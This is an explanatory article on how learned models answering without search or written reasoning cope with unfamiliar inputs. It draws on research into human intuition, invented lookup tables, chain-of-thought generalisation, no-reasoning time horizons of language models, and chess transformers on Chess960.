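# How fast pattern completion in learned models copes with unfamiliar situations

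## What fast pattern completion is and how its failures are measured

Pattern completion means using regularities learned from past cases to fill in the missing part of an input. The missing part can be the next word of a sentence, the best move in a chess position, tomorrow's weather map or the answer to an exam question. Most current machine-learning systems work this way. During training, an algorithm adjusts the system's numerical weights (many billions in a large model) until its outputs match a large set of examples. After training, the system uses only these weights to turn each new input into an output.

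Fast pattern completion works very well on inputs that resemble the training examples. It has more trouble when the resemblance is only partial, as when a patient has most signs of a common disease plus one finding that rules it out, or a robot has to work in a kitchen where someone has moved the cupboards. Researchers call such inputs out of distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. Almost every input is new in some ways and familiar in others, so the term is useful only when researchers say how the input differs. In practice, it matters how far performance falls on such inputs and whether a slower method that searches or reasons first would have done better.

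### Fast and slow answering

Fast answering means producing an output directly from the input, without first searching, simulating or writing out reasoning. Slow answering includes at least one of these steps before the output is final.

Chess programs can answer fast or slowly with the same weights. A neural network trained on chess takes in a position and scores every legal move, and a program answers fast when it simply plays the top-scoring move. It can also answer slowly by running a search, in which it tries a move on an internal board, tries the opponent's replies, scores the resulting positions with the network and repeats this along thousands of lines before it moves.

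A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens (a word or part of one). A reasoning model is slow because it writes a long chain of thought before it answers, so a tester who wants a fast answer has to prevent that writing. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani told two OpenAI models to give the answer as their very first token. One question asked for a famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used for brewing sake. Answering takes three steps (find the grain, take its first letters, find the physicist), and the models could not write any of them down. GPT-6 Astra was right in all 20 attempts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was wrong in all 20. OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens each time, and Subramani had made up the questions, so they are very unlikely to have been in the models' training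 data.

Neither clock time nor the amount of computation alone determines whether an answer is "fast" in the sense used here. A good chess engine answers slowly in this sense because it searches, even though it can examine thousands of positions while a large language model produces a single token. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* ("CoT" is chain of thought) appended a meaningless count (1, 2, 3 and so on up to 500) to competition mathematics problems. Astra's accuracy without written reasoning rose by about 12 points, from 77%. The most likely explanation is that the filler gave the model more token positions at which to compute, although it contained no reasoning.

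Some newer designs make the boundary between fast pattern completion and deliberation less clear. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* explains that a looped transformer passes its intermediate results through the same layers more than once. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model, runs its 22 layers twice. Astra may also use looping. A trade publication reported that it does, and according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the model's use of the technique. Subramani suspects that looping explains much of Astra's success, since each extra pass is another chance to retrieve a fact. An answer produced this way still counts as fast because the hidden passes, though a little like deliberation, leave no written reasoning and involve no explicit search.

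### When people can trust a fast answer

Psychologists had been studying fast pattern completion in people for decades. In the 1980s Gary Klein and two colleagues looked at how fire commanders decide what to do when they have no time to compare plans. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that a commander usually considered only one option, though the researchers had expected him to compare two. He recognised the kind of fire, and that brought a plan to mind. He then imagined carrying it out. If the plan seemed to work, he used it. If it had a flaw, he changed it, and he turned to the next most plausible idea only if he couldn't easily fix the first.

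This is the recognition-primed decision model, which combines fast and slow answering. The commander comes up with a plan by fast pattern completion, then briefly imagines carrying it out. This second, slower step gives the commander a chance to notice that the plan fits the usual fire but not this one.

Daniel Kahneman's early experience gave him less reason to trust intuition. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he remained confident in his judgments. Given their different experiences, he and Klein expected to disagree when they began writing together, but they mostly agreed.

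Kahneman and Klein start from Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as just recognition. A situation supplies a cue, and the cue brings up an answer stored in memory. For this to work, the environhas to be regular enough to supply valid cues, and the person needs enough practice to learn them, which in most trades also requires good feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. Stock traders don't meet the first, because any public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already have moved the price. In some environments, experience teaches the wrong thing. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked them by feeling the patients' tongues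 without washing his hands in between, which spread the disease and made his hunches come true.

The two conditions are a rule of thumb drawn from many earlier studies, and Kahneman and Klein don't say how much regularity is enough. They are firmer that a person can be skilled at some tasks in a job and not others. An auditor, for example, may be expert with accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud. They are also firmer that confidence is a bad guide to accuracy, because a hunch based on long practice feels the same as one with no such basis.

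Both conditions apply fairly naturally to machines. A network's practice is its training set, and its feedback is the correct output attached to each example. An unfamiliar input is one that its training did not prepare it for.

### Missing and misleading cues in a small network

A Hopfield network is a memory that restores a whole pattern from a damaged copy. Language models have a very different structure, so it is only an illustration here, but we can work out how it behaves on good and bad cues with a little arithmetic.

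An example network has 100 units, each of which is either +1 or −1, and stores five patterns, each a random string of 100 such values. Each pair of units shares a connection. Multiplying the two units' values in each pattern, adding up the five products and dividing by 100 gives the connection's strength. Recall starts with the units set to a cue. Each unit then adds up the values of all the others, weighted by the connections, and takes the sign of the total as its new value.

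Suppose the cue matches one of the stored patterns in 70 units and differs from it in 30. Its overlap with that pattern is (70 − 30)/100 = 0.4, which is how strongly the pattern pushes each unit towards its correct value. Each of the other four patterns resembles the cue only by chance and adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so together they add noise with a standard deviation of about √4 × 0.1 = 0.2. A unit comes out wrong only if the noise opposes the push and exceeds it. This means the noise must be more than two standard deviations in one direction, which happens about 2% of the time. One update therefore cuts the errors from 30 units to about two, and further updates usually remove the rest.

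If the cue is weakened so that only 52 units are right, the overlap drops to 0.04, a fifth of the noise. One update reduces the share of wrong units only from 48% to about 42%. If the network keeps updating its units one at a time, it always settles into some stable state, so it always returns an answer. With a cue this weak, the answer is often wrong, because about three times in four at least one other stored pattern happens to match the cue better than the intended one does.

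The 52-unit cue is an example of a missing cue, in which the features the system relies on are absent, or nearly so, and the output depends largely on chance. With a misleading cue, a familiar feature is present but its usual response is wrong. If the right response is pattern A but 70 units of the cue match pattern B, the arithmetic is the same as for the good cue, with the same 2% of errors after one update. The network restores B almost perfectly, so the result looks undamaged even though it is wrong.

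Kahneman and Klein's well-known example of a misleading cue is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The round numbers make it easy to subtract $1 from $1.10, so the answer that comes to mind is 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents. About half of the students at the most selective American universities gave the wrong answer, as did 90% at somewhat less selective ones, although checking it takes seconds.

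Their example of missing experience is firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural steel has lost its heat shielding in some unexpected way. No commander has had a chance to learn how such a building behaves. But if the fire also resembles an ordinary high-rise fire, the commander has a familiar but misleading cue. Whether a cue is missing or misleading depends on what the system has learned to respond to, and an observer can't always tell that from the situation.

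### Measuring the damage

The simplest measure is the drop in a system's score from familiar items to unfamiliar ones. A system that scores 90% on familiar items and 60% on unfamiliar ones has a drop of 30 points.

How bad a drop from 90% to 60% accuracy is depends on the chance baseline, the score of a system that picks at random among the permitted answers. If the answers are free text, the baseline is close to zero and the system has lost about a third of its performance. If every question is yes-or-no, the baseline is 50%, so the system has fallen from 40 points above chance to 10 and lost three-quarters of its margin. A common correction divides the margin above chance by the largest margin possible, which puts tests with different numbers of options on one scale.

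The baseline also helps to tell the two kinds of cue apart. When a cue is merely missing, a yes-or-no score should drift towards 50%. A misleading cue can push the score well below that. A system that gets 15% on a yes-or-no test is not guessing; something in the questions is steering it to the wrong answer. (The averages can hide this if the usual response happens to be right for half the items, which is one reason for paired tests, where two nearly identical questions with opposite answers count as a single item.)

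Sorting items into familiar and unfamiliar is easy only in artificial tasks, where an experimenter can list the training examples and work out their coverage (roughly, the new inputs whose correct outputs the examples determine). Nobody can do that for a model trained on a large part of the internet, so researchers instead use questions they have just invented or old questions with a detail changed.

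Difficulty is easy to confuse with novelty, and another of Subramani's questions shows how much the confusion could matter. The question is which chemical element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Longer versions don't mention Belgrade, and the model has to work through more and more steps to identify the city first.

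| Where the question starts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube, and its farthest-downstream capital | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm, and the longest river through it | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The city where Einstein was born | 20% | 0% | 20 |

All four versions are new in the same sense, because Subramani made them up from facts that anyone can look up, and they differ only in the number of steps. The gap between 70% and 62% is within the noise for 50 attempts, but the fall from 100% to 20% is not. If someone had compared the Belgrade question with a six-step question on an unfamiliar subject, they might have blamed the subject for a drop caused by the extra steps.

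To remedy this, researchers can match familiar and unfamiliar questions so that they need the same number of steps, or take a person the same time, and differ only in how similar they are to past cases. They can also test the same questions with a slower method, such as written reasoning. If written reasoning solves nearly all the unfamiliar questions, those questions were at least fair and solvable, and the drop in accuracy comes from answering fast. This check is imperfect because written reasoning helps with long questions as well as unfamiliar ones.

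### How much language models can do without written reasoning

A good deal of recent evidence on task difficulty uses a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The models METR tests may reason as they work. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and many co-authors, estimates time horizons without that reasoning.

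*Think Fast*, a paper published in June 2026, covers 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks that include mathematics, code, factual knowledge and puzzles. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning before they answered. The researchers also needed to know how long a person would take to answer each question with pencil, paper and calculator. Some benchmarks came with these times, the team ran small trials for others, and for the rest it used estimates from another language model, Claude Opus 4.7. The team then fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate against the logarithm of human time, and found the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

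GPT-5.5's horizon is about three minutes. Across models, the horizon has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, about half as fast as in METR's earlier trend for models that reason in writing. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 167 to 691 days for the doubling time and under a minute to about an hour for GPT-5.5's horizon.

Readers who discussed *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* online pointed to some reasons for the imprecise estimate. One noticed that models seemed to do well on tasks of under a minute and of about an hour, but badly on those in between. Another traced this to a single benchmark, on detecting sabotage, which supplied nearly all the tasks longer than half an hour in the main analysis. The same reader worried about the human completion times that Claude had estimated. When the researchers kept only measured times,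 the doubling time barely changed, to 349 days, but its interval widened to more than five years. The team replied that its conclusions held when it dropped the benchmarks one at a time. The trend looks real, but its exact pace is uncertain.

The level is already out of date. At the June trend, models would have reached a horizon of seven minutes by 2028, but GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks in the rerun, which together hold about 29,000 questions, and a curve fitted to so many near-perfect scores gave 2.5 hours with no meaningful upper limit. So the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got 19 minutes, with an interval from eight minutes to an hour. The assumption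 is plausible, but the result depends heavily on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate measurement by the UK AI Security Institute, which found a horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

The horizon shrinks from 19 minutes to about a minute and a half at 80% success, and performance varies widely between tasks. Without written reasoning, Astra solved 92% of the abstract visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5, and made no errors on arithmetic or on chains of up to ten lookups. Sudoku scores rose only from 25% to 31%. Astra scored 15% on KenKen, a similar number puzzle, and its horizon on those puzzles alone is around 15 seconds.

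These measures capture how much work a model can do before it writes anything, not how unfamiliar a question is. A question that takes a person a long time to solve may require steps the model has practised many times. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks include some factual recall, so the headline number tracks reasoning imperfectly. The horizon is also calculated by pooling all the questions, without comparing a familiar question with an altered version that takes the same work. Subramani estimates that a person who knew the facts could answer the chains that Astra misses in under two minutes, far below Astra's estimated horizon. A model could also earn a long horizon on problems close to those in its training, then fail a ten-second question because one detail had changed. To tell how much of a failure is due to novelty, a researcher has to know what the model has already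 learned, which is easiest when the researcher has invented everything the model was trained on.

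## Small models trained on invented lookup tables

Researchers train small networks from random weights only on tables that a program has filled in at random, so that they know exactly what is unfamiliar to a model. Random tables also prevent the model from inferring one entry from another. In ordinary arithmetic, a model that has seen 3 + 5 could get 5 + 3 because order doesn't matter in addition, but in a random table the entry for (3, 5) gives no information about the entry for (5, 3).

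*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses invented lookup tables to define pattern completion precisely enough to predict which new inputs it can handle.

### Swapping parts that behave alike

The basic task takes three tokens as input and has two steps. One table maps the first two tokens to an intermediate value, and another maps that value and the third token to the answer, f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃). The training data includes the three tokens and the answer, but never the intermediate value.

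A toy version might have six training examples:

| First two tokens | Third token | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A B | 1 | red |
| A B | 2 | green |
| A B | 3 | blue |
| C D | 1 | red |
| C D | 2 | green |
| E F | 4 | white |

Suppose the test input is C D 3, which isn't in the table. The pairs A B and C D give the same answer as each other when followed by 1 and when followed by 2, which suggests that they lead to the same intermediate value. If so, they are interchangeable, and since A B 3 is blue, C D 3 must be blue.

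No such argument works for the input E F 1, because E F appears only with 4, and no other pair appears with 4. The answer is red if E F leads to the same intermediate value as A B, but it could be any colour if E F leads to a different value. Both possibilities fit all six examples, so even a person with unlimited time could only guess.

Chang and colleagues turn this into general definitions. Two fragments that fill the same positions in an input are functionally k-equivalent if the training data contain both of them in at least k identical contexts, and the answers agree in every context they share. A B and C D are equivalent for k = 2 but not for k = 3. The substitution graph has a node for every possible input and links two inputs if swapping equivalent fragments turns one into the other. The k-coverage of a training set contains every input connected by a path of links to at least one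 training example. C D 3 is covered because it is one link from the training example A B 3, while E F 1 has no links and is not covered. Coverage depends only on the data, so a researcher can calculate it before choosing a network.

The threshold k matters because two pairs can agree by accident. If there are 50 tokens, two pairs picked at random have a 1 in 50 chance of leading to the same intermediate value. If they don't, they have a 1 in 50 chance of giving the same answer in any one context. So when two pairs agree in the only context they share, the odds that they are interchangeable are about even. If they share two contexts and agree in both, the odds rise to about 50 to 1.

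### How much evidence a network needs

For the main experiment, Chang and colleagues used 50 tokens and networks built like GPT-2. They set aside 30% of the entries in each table and drew 10,000 training examples from the roughly 61,000 inputs that use only the remaining entries. They then tested the networks on new inputs that combined familiar table entries in a new way, and on inputs that needed at least one entry that had never appeared in training.

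Accuracy on inputs that needed a missing entry stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long training went on. This is a pure case of a missing cue. The data don't determine the answer, so a slower method would also have failed.

Even 5,000 examples would have put every new combination of familiar entries inside coverage at k = 1, but one shared context was weak evidence in practice, as the odds above would suggest. The network learned combinations with many shared contexts much faster than those with few, which still lagged after tens of thousands of passes through the data. An input made entirely of familiar parts can therefore still be hard if those parts have rarely appeared in comparable settings. Chang and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why language models struggle with rare facts.

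The network's internal activity fits this account. Pairs with the same intermediate value came to produce similar activity in the network's early layers, although that value never appeared in the training data. Pairs that shared more contexts produced more similar activity. When the researchers copied this activity from one input into another, the answer changed to match.

How many examples would it take to bring every new combination inside coverage? A rough argument gives the same formula that Chang and colleagues prove. With n tokens there are n³ possible inputs, so N random examples include any particular input with a probability of about N/n³. Two pairs share a context if the training set has both of them with the same third token. Over n possible third tokens, they share on average n × (N/n³)² = N²/n⁵ contexts. While this number is small, the chance that they share at least k contexts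 is roughly (N²/n⁵)ᵏ. Each pair has about n others with the same intermediate value and needs a link to at least one of them, so n × (N²/n⁵)ᵏ has to reach about 1. Solving for N gives

N ≈ nᶜ, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k.

The exponent c is 2 if the learner needs one shared context and 2.25 if it needs two, and it approaches 2.5 as the number needed, k, grows. Chang and colleagues measured 2.26 by training networks on tables with between 50 and 200 tokens. With that exponent, doubling the number of tokens multiplies the data required by nearly five. With 50 tokens, the network failed on new combinations until it had about 20,000 training examples, a third of the usable inputs, and then abruptly got almost all of them right.

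Larger networks didn't need less data. The exponent was 2.13 for a network with 68 million parameters, 2.26 for one with 96 million and 2.28 for one with 1.5 billion. It also stayed within the predicted range for Mamba, an architecture that keeps a running summary of its input instead of looking back at earlier tokens. Chang and colleagues conclude that the structure of the data determines how much of it is needed. The evidence is a little less consistent for a task in which two separate lookups feed a final one, where the exponent fell from 2.47 to 2.17 as the networks grew. For three lookups in a row, it was about 2.6 at both the smallest and the largest size.

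### When one token acts through two paths

The task becomes much harder if the second table also reads the second token, so that this token affects the answer both directly and through the intermediate value. A B and C D may still lead to the same intermediate value, but swapping them can now change the answer, because B and D can affect the second step differently. Two pairs are interchangeable only if they share both the intermediate value and the second token. With 50 tokens, each pair has about 50 others with the same intermediate value, but only about one of those also has the same second token. Chang and colleagues call this problem path ambiguity.

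The networks failed to master the task even when trained on 50,000 of the 61,000 usable inputs. The 1.5-billion-parameter network did no better, and Mamba failed in a similar way. One network reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data, but its internal activity showed that it had learned a separate version of each intermediate value for every second token. It had in effect memorised many small tables when one general table would have been enough.

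Chang and colleagues think path ambiguity may be one reason language models have had trouble with planning, where a single fact can affect a plan at several points, but they didn't test this.

### Whether written reasoning extends the boundary

In the results so far, the networks answered fast. When Chang and colleagues trained them to write down each intermediate value before the answer, the exponent for three lookups in a row fell from 2.58 to 1.76. Tasks with two, three and five lookups then needed about the same amount of data, since each written value turns the next step into a single lookup. Path ambiguity became less severe but didn't go away, probably because writing down a value doesn't show the network which of the pairs leading to it are interchangeable.

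In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic. They trained networks to apply two operations in a row to short strings of letters, writing out the steps. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The networks scored 100% on sequences they had trained on. But when they trained on three of the four possible sequences and were tested on the fourth, they got 0.01% of the answers right. The written steps were correct, but the answers followed the most similar sequence from training, which was a misleading cue.

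After training on four-letter strings, the networks also failed on strings of three or five letters, and they tended to add or drop letters to make four. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they fine-tuned two much larger open models. They called written reasoning a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

We can learn little about reasoning from some of these failures. In the conditions where the networks scored 0%, the test used an operation absent from training, and no method can apply an operation from its name alone. In another test, the networks trained on the two operations in one order and were tested on the reverse order. They got every answer right but every written step wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so the networks could reuse the steps they had learned. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues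 that a combination should count as unfamiliar only if it maps inputs to outputs in a new way, which the reversed order did not.

The 0.01% result is more serious, but it fits the account of coverage. Moving the first letter of one string to the end can give the same intermediate string as shifting the letters of another string along the alphabet. The training data can show that the two cases then behave alike, but only when the next operation is the alphabet shift, because the other sequence is held out for the test. So the new sequence has at most one shared context to support it, and Chang's networks learned most slowly with that level of evidence. Zhao and colleagues found that their networks learned the missing sequence quickly once it made up about 0.015% of some further training data.

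In a November 2026 study, *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou used richer training data and got much better results on new combinations. They fine-tuned the small open language model Qwen3-4B to carry out chains of five operations on strings of symbols, such as reversing or duplicating them. They trained one set of models to write out every step and another to give only the answer. In some runs, one operation appeared in training only by itself.

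| Training data | Steps in test | With written steps | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step chains | 3 | 99% | 76% |
| Three-step chains | 9 | 79% | 5% |
| Mixed lengths, "duplicate" only by itself | 3 | 94% | 39% |
| Mixed lengths, "duplicate" only by itself | 9 | 67% | 3% |

Written reasoning clearly extended these models' abilities to longer chains and new combinations. But unlike Zhao's small networks, Qwen3-4B had already been trained on a lot of text, and its training data included each operation in many settings.

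Accuracy still fell with length, from 99.3% on three steps to 79% on nine. If every step were equally reliable, the three-step figure would mean 99.8% accuracy per step, and nine steps would all come out right 98% of the time. The 79% means that each step in the longer chains was only about 97.4% reliable, so individual steps became less reliable when the chain was longer than any in training. This is a milder form of what Zhao and colleagues saw. Liang and colleagues also prove that the error on a whole chain is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on its steps, as long as the steps resemble those in training. If the steps are unfamiliar, the bound gains an extra term for each one.

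### Why it matters what the model writes down

*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) offers an explanation of why written reasoning can reach so far beyond its training examples. The explanation applies when each new token depends only on the last few. One can then draw the task as a de Bruijn graph, in which each node is a short run of tokens and each link adds one token to reach the next run. A complete piece of reasoning is a path through the graph.

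A few links can make up a huge number of paths. For example, a simplified task with ten stages and three possible states at each stage has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths but only 81 links, if any state can follow any state of the stage before. About 60 random examples will usually include every link, and a model that has learned the links can follow any of the paths. Nadgir and colleagues prove that for a graph with E links, covering all but a fraction ε of the paths takes at most E/ε random examples on average. The transformers they trained needed data in proportion to the number of links. Some could reproduce more than 95% of the paths after training on as few as one in a hundred billion of them.

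This works only if the structure is visible in the text. When the researchers disguised the tokens with a code that changed from one position to the next, the networks didn't learn the simpler underlying graph and needed as much data as expected for the disguised one.

Nadgir and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to solve equations in one unknown. One version wrote down the current equation after every operation and solved 97.3% of the test problems. Another wrote only the operations ("subtract 10 from both sides") and solved 58.7%, hardly more than the 56.4% solved by a version that answered without any reasoning. So a model can write out its steps and still be only about as accurate as one that guesses quickly. When the version that wrote only operations answered correctly, its written steps contained a mistake about a sixth of the time.

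Random errors disrupted the version that kept track of the equation more than the version that wrote only operations. When the researchers replaced 30% of the operations with random ones, which the model could have undone in later steps, the version with equations got 190 problems right, compared with 428 for the version without them. An error in one written equation tends to carry over into the next, while the version without equations depended less on what it had already written.

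A model can also write down everything it needs and then use the wrong part of it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained six-layer transformers to evaluate nested expressions in arithmetic modulo 10. One kind of model could read everything it had written so far, while the other could read only the part of the expression it was working on and passed each result up to the level above. Both were almost perfect on reasoning up to the maximum length in training. At 1.25 to 1.5 times that length, accuracy fell to 24.5% for the model that could read everything but was 99.3% for the other, which still scored 76.4% at more than five times the training maximum.

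Yang and colleagues trace the collapse to shortcuts. In the training examples, a number elsewhere in the notes might happen to equal the right answer, and copying it is simpler than working the answer out. In longer examples the two no longer match, and the model's own notes give it misleading cues. This partly reconciles Zhao's result with the later ones. Written reasoning generalises when each step relies on a small amount of relevant text, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that steps will do so.

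The form of the notes also matters in a more practical task. In *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to find a path across grids of up to 6 × 6 squares and tested it on grids of up to 10 × 10. Notes that described each move in words did little to help it generalise. When the notes also gave the updated coordinates after every move, the model solved 92% of the larger grids.

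### What carries over to large models

Chang and colleagues chose tasks in which swapping equivalent parts is the main way to generalise, but they name two other ways that real tasks often allow. One is to learn a general property of an operation, such as the fact that order doesn't matter in addition. The other is to reuse one operation in several places. Their two tables had nothing in common, but in language the same fact can be used at any step. For example, "Michelle was born in 1964" helps to answer both a question about Michelle and one about Barack's wife.

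Ordinary transformers don't always make this connection. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, trained a GPT-2-like network on made-up facts, 95% of which also appeared in two-step questions. On two-step questions about the other 5%, its accuracy without written reasoning was near zero. They then added copies of all the facts, each with a placeholder in front that moved it to the position it would have in the second step of a question. Accuracy on the held-out questions eventually became perfect, although they added no new two-step examples. Adding copies of only the held-out 5% of facts didn't work.

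Another solution is a looped transformer, which can look up a fact in the same layers at every step. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), looped networks trained from scratch could combine facts that had never appeared together in a multi-step example, while ordinary transformers struggled. But looping has limits. A looped network in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) learned to follow chains of up to five links, was perfect on chains of eight and dropped to chance at ten. On nested logical formulas, the accuracy of a network trained to a depth of eight declined gradually and was still above 90% at a depth of 14.

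The exact boundary in Chang's experiments doesn't apply to large language models, because they learn from text full of regularities that random tables lack. Chang and colleagues thought their result on network size might explain why larger language models had improved so little at multi-step questions. That observation is now out of date, as GPT-6 Astra has since completed chains of lookups without error.

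The de Bruijn account has some direct support in larger models. Nadgir and colleagues restricted Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B to the question and their most recent reasoning, about a tenth of the usual total. Both models kept roughly 90% of their normal accuracy on school mathematics problems and 80% on harder competition problems. On graduate-level science questions, the smaller model kept 65% and the larger one 80%, so older reasoning matters more for some tasks than for others.

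If an arbitrary fact is absent from both the training data and the prompt, and nothing else implies it, neither a larger network nor more written reasoning will supply it.

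## Chess played without looking ahead

The rules of chess determine how good every move is, even on a board nobody has seen before, so a slow method can always find a good move given enough time. Most games reach a new position within a few dozen moves, and a network that plays without search then has to rely on what it learned from other positions.

### Copying an engine's judgement

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers to reproduce the evaluations of Stockfish 16, a very strong chess engine that searches ahead. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish evaluate each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. Each of the resulting 15.3 billion examples contains a position, a move and Stockfish's estimate of the player's chance of winning after that move.

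The transformer takes the position and one possible move, and returns a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chance. The move's score is the average of the ranges, weighted by these probabilities. A program plays the legal move with the highest score. The program doesn't search through future moves, but the transformer was trained on scores from an engine that did.

The largest model, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.3% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training, so it can't have memorised most of the answers.

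The model's rating against other programs was only 2299. Chess masters who studied the games found that it usually lost to programs because of a single tactical blunder, which programs punish more reliably than people do. Searching through 400 simulated lines before each move raised the rating of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself, from 2418 to 2858 in the researchers' own tournament.

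The transformer had outside help. When its five best moves all had a winning chance above 99%, Stockfish chose among them, because the model tended to play aimlessly in won positions. More importantly, a separate program supplied the list of legal moves, as is standard for chess engines. Without that list, the top choice of a model trained on move values was legal in at most 10.5% of positions, depending on the test set. That model had never seen illegal moves in training, so it scored them arbitrarily. A version trained to predict Stockfish's best move learned the rules, and its choices were legal at least 99.5% of the time.

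### Shuffled starting positions

Chess960, or Fischer random chess, uses the normal rules and pieces but shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, so memorised openings are of little use. Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest model, with 9 million parameters, on it. The model's rating against bots was 2054 in ordinary chess and 1539 in Chess960. A player rated 515 points below an opponent can expect to score about 5% of the points. The comparison is rough, though, because Lichess rates the two games separately.

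For *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter model to name Stockfish's best move. On Lichess, the model was rated 1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Chess960. But against weakened versions of Stockfish, its score fell from 61% in ordinary chess to 36% in Chess960.

Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because Stockfish searches in the same way from any starting position, while people also rely on memorised openings. A rating measures strength relative to the opposition, so if shuffling the pieces makes both players weaker, the rating needn't change. This is plausible, but the Lichess games are weak evidence for it. People made up 57% of the opponents in Chess960 and only 14% in ordinary chess, and Ruoss's model had already done much better against people than against programs. The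 model also drew 41% of its ordinary games, partly because it couldn't detect when a position was repeating, so it may have drawn some games it would otherwise have won. Each rating is also based on only 100 games.

A third study helps explain the difference. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on ordinary chess and Chess960, then entered it in tournaments alongside Ruoss's grandmaster-level model. The two models performed equally well in ordinary chess, but the new model was 70 points ahead in Chess960.

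Both tournament studies used the same levels of Stockfish in the two games, so we can calculate how far each model's rating moved relative to Stockfish's.

| Model | Measured against | Change from ordinary chess to Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 9 million parameters | Bots on Lichess | −515 |
| Mészáros and colleagues | People and bots on Lichess | +21 |
| Mészáros and colleagues | Stockfish levels 0 to 4 | about −240 |
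| Ruoss and colleagues, grandmaster-level model | Stockfish levels 10 and 15 | about −80 |
| Schultz and colleagues, also trained on Chess960 | Stockfish levels 10 and 15 | about −5 |

Every model trained only on ordinary chess lost strength against engines. Ruoss's larger model seems to have lost far less than the smaller one, but their opponents differed, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to size. Training with shuffled positions removed nearly all of the loss.

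The opening moves in Mészáros's study show one way a model can go wrong. In ordinary chess, moving the queen's pawn or the pawn beside it two squares forward is a sound first move. The model did this from 72% of the 959 shuffled starting positions, while Stockfish did so from only 28%. In Chess960 the pawns stand on their usual squares, so they are a misleading cue when the arrangement of the pieces behind them makes another move better.

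Search helped about as much in Chess960 as in ordinary chess. When Schultz and colleagues let their model search through 2,000 simulated lines, it gained 340 points in ordinary chess and 324 in Chess960. With this search, a move took about 12 minutes.

### Legal moves on very strange boards

Following the rules was much easier for these networks than playing well. Mészáros and colleagues removed from the training data every position in which a side had more pieces of one type than it starts with, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the model on such positions and on stranger ones, without giving it a list of legal moves.

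| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56% |
| Games with extra pieces of one type | 97% | 30% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96% | 23% |
| Boards with up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks | 90% | 2% |

The last column makes the decline in the shuffled starting positions look larger than it is, because many first moves are about equally good. Two-thirds of the model's choices there were among Stockfish's top five. Equally good moves don't explain the decline on the boards full of knights, where only 14% of the model's choices were even in the top ten.

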